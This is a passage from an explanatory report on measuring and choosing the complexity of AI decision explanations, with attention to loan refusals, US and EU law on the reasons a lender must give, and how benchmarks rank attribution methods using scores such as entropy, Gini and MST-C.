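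The researchers also chose models and questions that they expected to reveal differences, so their results suggest which property to prefer when we can't have them all, but don't show how often we have to choose. Simulated readers look useful for discarding bad candidates before step 6, but they can't replace that step.

### When people want the complete version

Because everyday explanations tend to be selective and contrastive, many researchers have concluded that AI explanations should be too. Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested whether people agree. They analysed answers from 698 people, each of whom imagined one of six situations, such as a refused loan, a medical diagnosis or a film recommendation. Everyone then ranked six explanations of the decision:

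- a complete list of the factors
- a counterfactual explanation
- a contrast with someone who got the opposite decision
- a contrast with their own past, when they had got the opposite decision
- a short comparison with a similar person who got the same decision
- a full comparison with such a person.

Overall, the complete list ranked highest for being understandable, useful, trustworthy and sufficiently detailed. People found it harder to pick out the important information in it than in most of the other explanations, but they said it helped them most to understand the decision.

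The refused loan was the exception. The most popular explanations for it were the counterfactual and the contrast with an approved customer, which the researchers suggest suit situations with a clear win or loss. The complete explanation for the loan also told the applicant, among other things, that she was "a single female with a monthly rent". Several participants objected to explanations that brought up personal characteristics, so they may have disliked the list's contents more than its length.

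Preferences also varied from person to person. Some participants disliked all comparisons, some disliked only comparisons with strangers, and others wanted to hear about people like themselves. About a fifth judged explanations by whether they mentioned particular features. In the loan scenario these were mostly employment and income, which people already believed were important. This is another reason not to use popularity as the check in step 6. Applicants may like a short letter that names the reason they expected even if it doesn't help them, and the study did not test whether participants understood the explanations they liked.

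### Layers, and who chooses the top one

If the bank doesn't know what a reader needs, it can let the reader choose the level of detail. Ahn and colleagues suggest that chatbots should offer simple and detailed versions, and let people click part of an explanation to ask what it means or why it matters. For the loan, the first layer might give the two changes, the second all four failed conditions with the bank's records for each, and the third the whole rule.

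Someone who wants to reapply can stop after two conditions, but a reader who opens all three layers sees 2 + 4 + 5 = 11 conditions, even though the whole rule has only five. Layers therefore work well for readers whose needs are unknown but poorly for an auditor, who should get the rule immediately. Each layer also has to be valid by itself, because many people will never open the next one. Ahn and colleagues think it is unrealistic to expect people who usually overlook explanations to engage with more complicated ones.

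The top layer therefore matters most, and in practice the bank writes it. Watson and Floridi assume that Bob does everything he can for Alice, and they leave games with rival explainers to future work. But a bank has its own interests, and it can choose among six true pairs of changes and four true guarantees of refusal. A bank that sells debt consolidation could always recommend lower debt. A bank with unreliable records of missed payments could always choose the one guarantee that leaves out missed payments. Nobody could detect either habit from a complexity score, because the options within each group are the same length and get the same score.

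The bank could remove some of this freedom by setting a rule before it sees any application, such as always recommending the changes that applicants can make soonest. An auditor could also compare many letters. If the bank chose at random among the four guarantees for people in our applicant's position, each failed condition would appear in three quarters of the letters. If missed payments never appeared, the auditor would know to investigate why.

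### What the law asks for

Legislators and courts have also addressed how much a refused applicant should be told. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender's statement of reasons to be specific and to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough. The bank therefore couldn't give our applicant only the explanation "You scored one point and needed three", even though it would be true and very short.

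As of August 2026, the official commentary from the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, does not require any particular number of reasons, but it says that giving more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". According to the CFPB, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered.

Our applicant failed four conditions, so the bank can list them all. The advice is harder to follow when many factors matter. If twelve factors contributed equally to a refusal, four accurate reasons would account for only a third of it. It also isn't obvious which four would be the "principal" ones, so the lender would again have to choose. If "helpful" means what people prefer, the experiments on refused loans don't clearly support a limit of four.

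European law does not set a number for how complex an explanation should be. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered what this phrase means in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025) explains that an Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

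The Court sets both an upper and a lower limit on complexity. The law firm Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* reports that information about the "procedures and principles" behind the decision has to be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* adds that merely handing over an algorithm doesn't meet this standard. But the explanation also has to be detailed enough for people to understand which of their personal data the company used and how, and to challenge the decision. According to SCL, it could be appropriate to say how far different data would have led to a different result.

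This last suggestion describes a counterfactual explanation, so the bank's two changes would be a reasonable start. They probably wouldn't be enough on their own, because they don't show that the bank also used credit history, missed payments and job tenure. An applicant can't challenge a record without knowing that the bank used it. The whole rule, together with the bank's record for each condition, would cover everything in a few lines. That rule is technically an algorithm, but the Court was concerned about explanations that people can't follow, so it presumably wouldn't object to an algorithm that fits in a sentence.

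The Court thus set the explanation's purpose, the first step of the procedure, and let that purpose determine the length. A customer may only want to know how to get a phone contract, but the explanation must still be good enough for them to challenge the decision. This is much closer to Nyrup and Robinson's view of purpose than to Watson and Floridi's.

The judgment also limits what the company can choose to leave out. CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a summary from a Swiss centre for banking law, explains that the company can keep the algorithm from the customer. But business secrecy doesn't prevent the information from going to an authority or a court, which has to weigh the interests on each side. So when a company says that a fuller explanation would reveal its secrets, the authority or court can read the full version and decide how much the customer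 should see.

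## Using complexity scores to rank explanation methods

A bank that sends thousands of letters will probably use one explanation method for all applicants rather than compare candidate explanations for each one. It may well pick the method that ranked first in a published benchmark. Turning the complexity scores of single explanations into a ranking of methods takes several steps, and a different choice at any step can change which method ranks first.

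### From a score to a ranking

DFKI's catalogue, VXAI, lists the scores we could compute. Besides the measures of concentration, it includes a size curve, which plots a threshold count at many thresholds. We can report each score per case or summarize it over a whole dataset.

The software library Quantus computes many of these scores. It covers faithfulness, complexity and three other properties: robustness (small changes to the input should barely change the explanation), randomization (changing the model should change the explanation) and localization (the weight should fall where people expect it to). Its complexity measures include the Gini index, under the name "Sparseness", and entropy, under the name "Complexity".

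A typical benchmark runs every method on the same cases, scores each explanation and averages the scores over the cases. Different measures use different scales, so the benchmark converts the averages to ranks or compares them with the score of a random explanation. It may average again over datasets, models or measures.

### A guide for climate scientists

In *Finding the right XAI method* (2023), Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues used Quantus to help climate scientists choose among attribution methods. They trained two neural networks on simulated annual temperature maps for 1920 to 2080 to identify the decade each map came from. One was a convolutional network, which detects local patterns, and the other was a simpler network that treats the map as a list of numbers. For each method, they averaged the scores of 50 randomly chosen explanations of correct predictions.

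They then converted each score q into a *skill score*, which compares it with the score of a map of random numbers between 0 and 1:

skill = 1 − q / q_random, if the best possible q is 0

skill = (q − q_random) / (1 − q_random), if the best possible q is 1

A skill of 0 is no better than the random map and a skill of 1 is perfect.

For the simpler network, entropy barely distinguished the explanations from random maps, while Gini showed clearer differences. Bommer and colleagues attribute this to noisy climate data and recommend Gini. But much of the gap would appear on any data, because entropy is on a logarithmic scale. The maps have 144 × 95 = 13,680 cells, and a random map has an entropy of about 9.33 and a Gini index of about 1/3. An explanation that spreads all its weight evenly over 35% of the cells would have a Gini skill of 0.47, as high as any method scored on this network, but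 an entropy skill of only 0.09. If the skill were computed from e^H instead of the entropy H, it would be about 0.57.

The methods with the simplest explanations by Gini were mostly those that estimate each cell's contribution, such as integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer. These methods were generally also the most faithful. Methods that only measure the network's sensitivity to each cell, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, gave more complex and less faithful explanations but did better on randomization.

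However, some of the simplicity has little to do with the network. Several contribution methods multiply the gradient by the input, and the researchers had standardized the temperatures so that a normal value was 0. Cells with normal temperatures therefore got contributions close to 0 even if the network was very sensitive to them.

One version of LRP, LRP-composite, broke the pattern on the convolutional network by giving simpler and more robust but less faithful explanations than related methods. The complexity rankings also changed between the two networks, so a method that gives simple explanations for one model may not do so for another. Bommer and colleagues don't name a best method overall, and they recommend deciding which properties matter for the task before looking at the scores.

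### Thirteen methods for reading documents

*DocXEval*, from October 2026, is a much larger study that compares 13 attribution methods on eight datasets and four models, using 17 measures. The models classify documents, label the words in them or answer questions about them. The most complex model uses the text, the order of the words, their layout on the page and an image of the page.

Attributions for these models start out as hundreds of thousands of numbers, which the researchers combine into groups. Each 16-by-16 patch of the image gets one group, and each word gets separate groups for its text, position and layout. The researchers add up the numbers in each group and scale down the totals for larger groups, so that a word doesn't look important just because the software split it into several tokens.

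The study averages each measure over the cases in a dataset, ranks the explanation methods for each of the 32 combinations of dataset and model, and averages the ranks. To rank methods on a property such as complexity, it also averages over that property's measures. The table shows the top four methods for three properties.

| Property | Top four methods |
|---|---|
| Complexity (simplest) | LIME, raw attention, occlusion, feature ablation |
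| Faithfulness | Occlusion, raw attention, feature ablation, integrated gradients |
| Robustness | Attention rollout, raw attention, integrated gradients, occlusion |

Feature ablation replaces one group at a time with a reference value and records how much the output changes. Occlusion does the same with a sliding window. Raw attention measures how strongly the model's attention links parts of the document, and attention rollout combines these links across layers.

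Three of the four simplest methods were thus also among the four most faithful. This is encouraging, but the faithfulness tests favoured two of these three methods. One test removes each group, using the same reference values as the attribution methods, and checks whether the change in output correlates with the group's attribution. Feature ablation defines the attribution as this change, so it should score nearly perfectly, and occlusion is closely related. The good result for raw attention is more informative because that method doesn't remove parts of the input.

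The researchers also tested whether the differences in rank were statistically significant. For the Gini index, most methods did not differ significantly, even though their average ranks were far apart. Someone who reads only the ranks would infer a clear order that may not exist.

The choice of complexity measure matters here too. *DocXEval* averages four measures in its overall complexity ranking, but some of them hardly agree. Entropy, Gini and a threshold count were moderately correlated, at about 0.54 to 0.66. The fourth, effective complexity, which checks the model's output as features change, had almost no correlation with entropy or Gini and none with the count.

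### One random pixel

Suppose a method picks one pixel at random, without using the model, and gives it all the weight. Its entropy is 0, a perfect score, and its Gini index is as high as the number of pixels allows. On the climate maps it would get a skill of 1.00 by both measures and easily beat every real method. Only a test that uses the model could detect this, so methods must meet a minimum level of faithfulness before they are ranked by complexity.

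This example also shows that the random map used in the climate guide is a limited control, because it represents only one kind of uninformative explanation, in which the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A map that gives every cell the same value is just as uninformative and gets a Gini skill of −0.5.

Shuffling the values in each explanation among its features is a useful extra control. It leaves the entropy and the Gini index unchanged but removes any connection between each value and its feature. If the shuffled explanation does about as well as the original on the faithfulness test, either the original is uninformative or the test is too weak to distinguish the two.

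### Thresholds, scaling and settings

*DocXEval*'s threshold count includes a group if its share of the total weight is above 0.001. As with the twelve equal loan conditions, a fixed threshold can exclude every group. A page with 400 words and 196 image patches has 1,396 groups if each word has separate groups for text, position and layout. An attribution that spreads its weight evenly gives each group a share of about 0.0007, so the count is zero, the best possible score. Signs of this problem would include a sudden improvement in scores on long documents and a large change in the ranking when we double or halve the threshold.

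Rescaling can change a score as well, unless it multiplies every value by the same number. Bommer and colleagues rescale the positive and negative values in a map separately, so that the largest positive value becomes 1 and the most negative becomes −1. Contributions of +10 and −1 become +1 and −1, which raises the entropy from 0.30 to 0.69, the maximum for two features.

The explanation that a benchmark scores may also differ from the one a person sees. In *DocXEval*, integrated gradients sometimes gave a word's text a positive contribution and its layout a negative one. The complexity measures count these as two parts. To draw a simpler picture, the researchers added up each word's contributions, but some cancelled out, and those words almost disappeared. The picture was easier to read than the score suggested, but it hid two strong influences for each of those words.

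Rankings also depend on how the researchers configure each method. They ran LIME with a penalty that pushes small weights to zero, and a larger penalty would generally have made its explanations even sparser. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from random samples, had the worst complexity score by a wide margin. It had 200 samples to estimate contributions for hundreds or even thousands of features. The researchers consider this too few for reliable results, so the poor score may be due more to the small number of samples than to the method.

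### Averages hide the worst letters

Suppose the lender with thirty inputs compares two methods on 100 applicants. The first names two features in every letter. The second names one feature in 95 letters and twenty in the other five. The second ranks as simpler because it averages 1.95 features per letter against 2, but five applicants get a letter that few people would finish. The ranking also doesn't show whether the averages differ by 0.05 features or by five.

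Error bars may not reveal such cases either. Bommer and colleagues report the standard error of the mean, which measures how precisely we know the average. With 50 cases, the standard error is about a seventh of the standard deviation, which measures how much the cases differ. For the lender, the 95th percentile and the maximum would be more useful than either.

A dataset's average score also depends on what counts as a case. When a model labels every word in a document, *DocXEval* treats each word's explanation as a separate case, so a form with 300 words has ten times as much influence on the average as a receipt with 30. This makes sense if we care about typical words, but if we care about typical documents, we should average within each document first.

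### Where the pixels lie

Entropy and the Gini index ignore the position of each value, which matters little for a list of loan conditions but a lot for an image. Suppose two maps of a 224-by-224 image each highlight 484 pixels with equal weight. In one map the pixels form a 22-by-22 square, and in the other they are scattered at random. The two maps have the same Gini index (0.99) and the same entropy (6.18). But we can describe the square in about 24 bits by giving its corner and width, while listing the scattered pixels takes about 3,900 bits.

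Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, proposed a score for the shape of the highlighted regions, called MST-C. It takes the 20% of pixels with the largest absolute values and finds the shortest network of lines that connects them all, known as a minimum spanning tree. It then combines the length of this tree with the area of the smallest convex shape that contains the pixels:

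MST-C = C × (number of pixels / length of tree) × (1 / √area)

C is the length of the image's diagonal. The score is high when the pixels sit next to each other in a small area. The published scores are about 100 times what this formula gives, and on that scale a solid disc would score about 320. The column of areas seems to contain the square roots of the areas. The table shows the average and standard deviation over 250 photographs for two image classifiers.

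| Method | ResNet34 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 ± 48 | 198 ± 39 |
| LRP-ε-z⁺-flat | 145 ± 12 | 140 ± 6 |
| LRP-ε | 131 ± 11 | 119 ± 5 |
| SHAP | 116 ± 6 | 118 ± 7 |
| Integrated gradients | 116 ± 4 | 118 ± 7 |

MST-C measures something the Gini index does not. In one pair of maps, the first had a lower Gini index (0.83 against 0.88) but a much higher MST-C (148 against 122), so the two measures disagreed about which map was simpler. In another pair, effective complexity was 50,172 and 50,176, while MST-C was 161 and 125. A 224-by-224 image has 50,176 pixels, so effective complexity had reached its ceiling and could hardly separate the two maps.

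The evidence that MST-C measures what people find easy to read is much weaker. Mesgari and colleagues compared it with other formulas and with their own impressions of the pictures, but they did no user study. They found no consistent correlation between MST-C and faithfulness, which they expected because the score is computed without using the model.

They also acknowledge that the score favours blobs. When they blurred LRP maps by increasing amounts in one experiment, the score peaked at 308, close to that of a solid disc, with much more blur than they thought looked best. Grad-CAM's stretched grid scores higher for the same reason. LRP-ε scored higher on ResNet34 than on VGG-16, apparently because an artefact of how ResNet shrinks images bunched the highlighted pixels into small clusters.

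Another limitation is that MST-C always uses 20% of the pixels. If a bird fills 2% of a photograph and a faithful map highlights only the bird, at least 90% of the pixels in the calculation lie outside the bird. MST-C should therefore supplement a measure of concentration.

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, from November 2026, measures noise instead. One of its two scores compares each pixel with its neighbours, estimates the variance of the unexplained fluctuations, and takes the negative logarithm, so a higher score means less noise. The paper's new attribution method scored 6.7 to 10.5 points above the next best on six image models, and each point means a tenfold drop in variance. Yet its average lead on faithfulness, which measures how well the maps rank the pixels, was only 0.44%.

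A noise score has the opposite weakness to Gini. The 484 scattered pixels get a much better Gini score (0.99) than a map that gives every pixel the same value (0). The flat map does better on the noise score, histogram entropy and file size, although it contains no information about which pixels matter. The noise score also depends on scale, and dividing every value in a map by a thousand adds six points, so we need to put all the maps on the same scale before comparing them.

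Position is more natural to measure in documents, because we often know which word the model is labelling. *DocXEval* calculates how much of the weight falls in the same row or column as that word, and the typical distance of the weight from it. Integrated gradients put its weight further from the word than occlusion or raw attention did on all four word-labelling datasets. This matches the researchers' impression that its explanations were hard to read. But an explanation with weight far from the word could still be faithful if the model uses a heading at the top of the page.

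### What to report with a complexity score

Most of these problems are easy to spot if researchers report how they calculated the score. The table lists what they should state, with invented entries for the lender's four-feature surrogates.

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit | One input feature, with region counted once |
| Reference input | The average approved applicant |
| Faithfulness floor | 90% agreement on nearby cases, and at least 80% on approvals and refusals separately |
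| Formula | Number of features with non-zero weight |
| Threshold | Weights below 1% of the largest count as zero |
| Distribution across cases | Median 4 features, 95th percentile 9, maximum 17 |
| Random control | Surrogates using four random features agree on 71% of cases |
| Test with people | 48 of 60 applicants correctly predicted the effect of a change |

Papers should name the reference input and explain why it was chosen, as *DocXEval* does. The researchers replaced random parts of the documents with several candidate reference values and chose the ones that reduced the models' performance least. They reasoned that, because all the candidates remove information, a larger drop probably came from giving the model unnatural inputs. They chose the marker that stands for a hidden word for text and the average image for images.

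The report should also give the number of cases for which a method produces no explanation that meets the floor. Otherwise a method could improve its average complexity by failing on the hardest cases. The lender might find that its surrogates meet the floor for only 88% of applicants, and the other 12% may be the ones whose refusals most need explaining.
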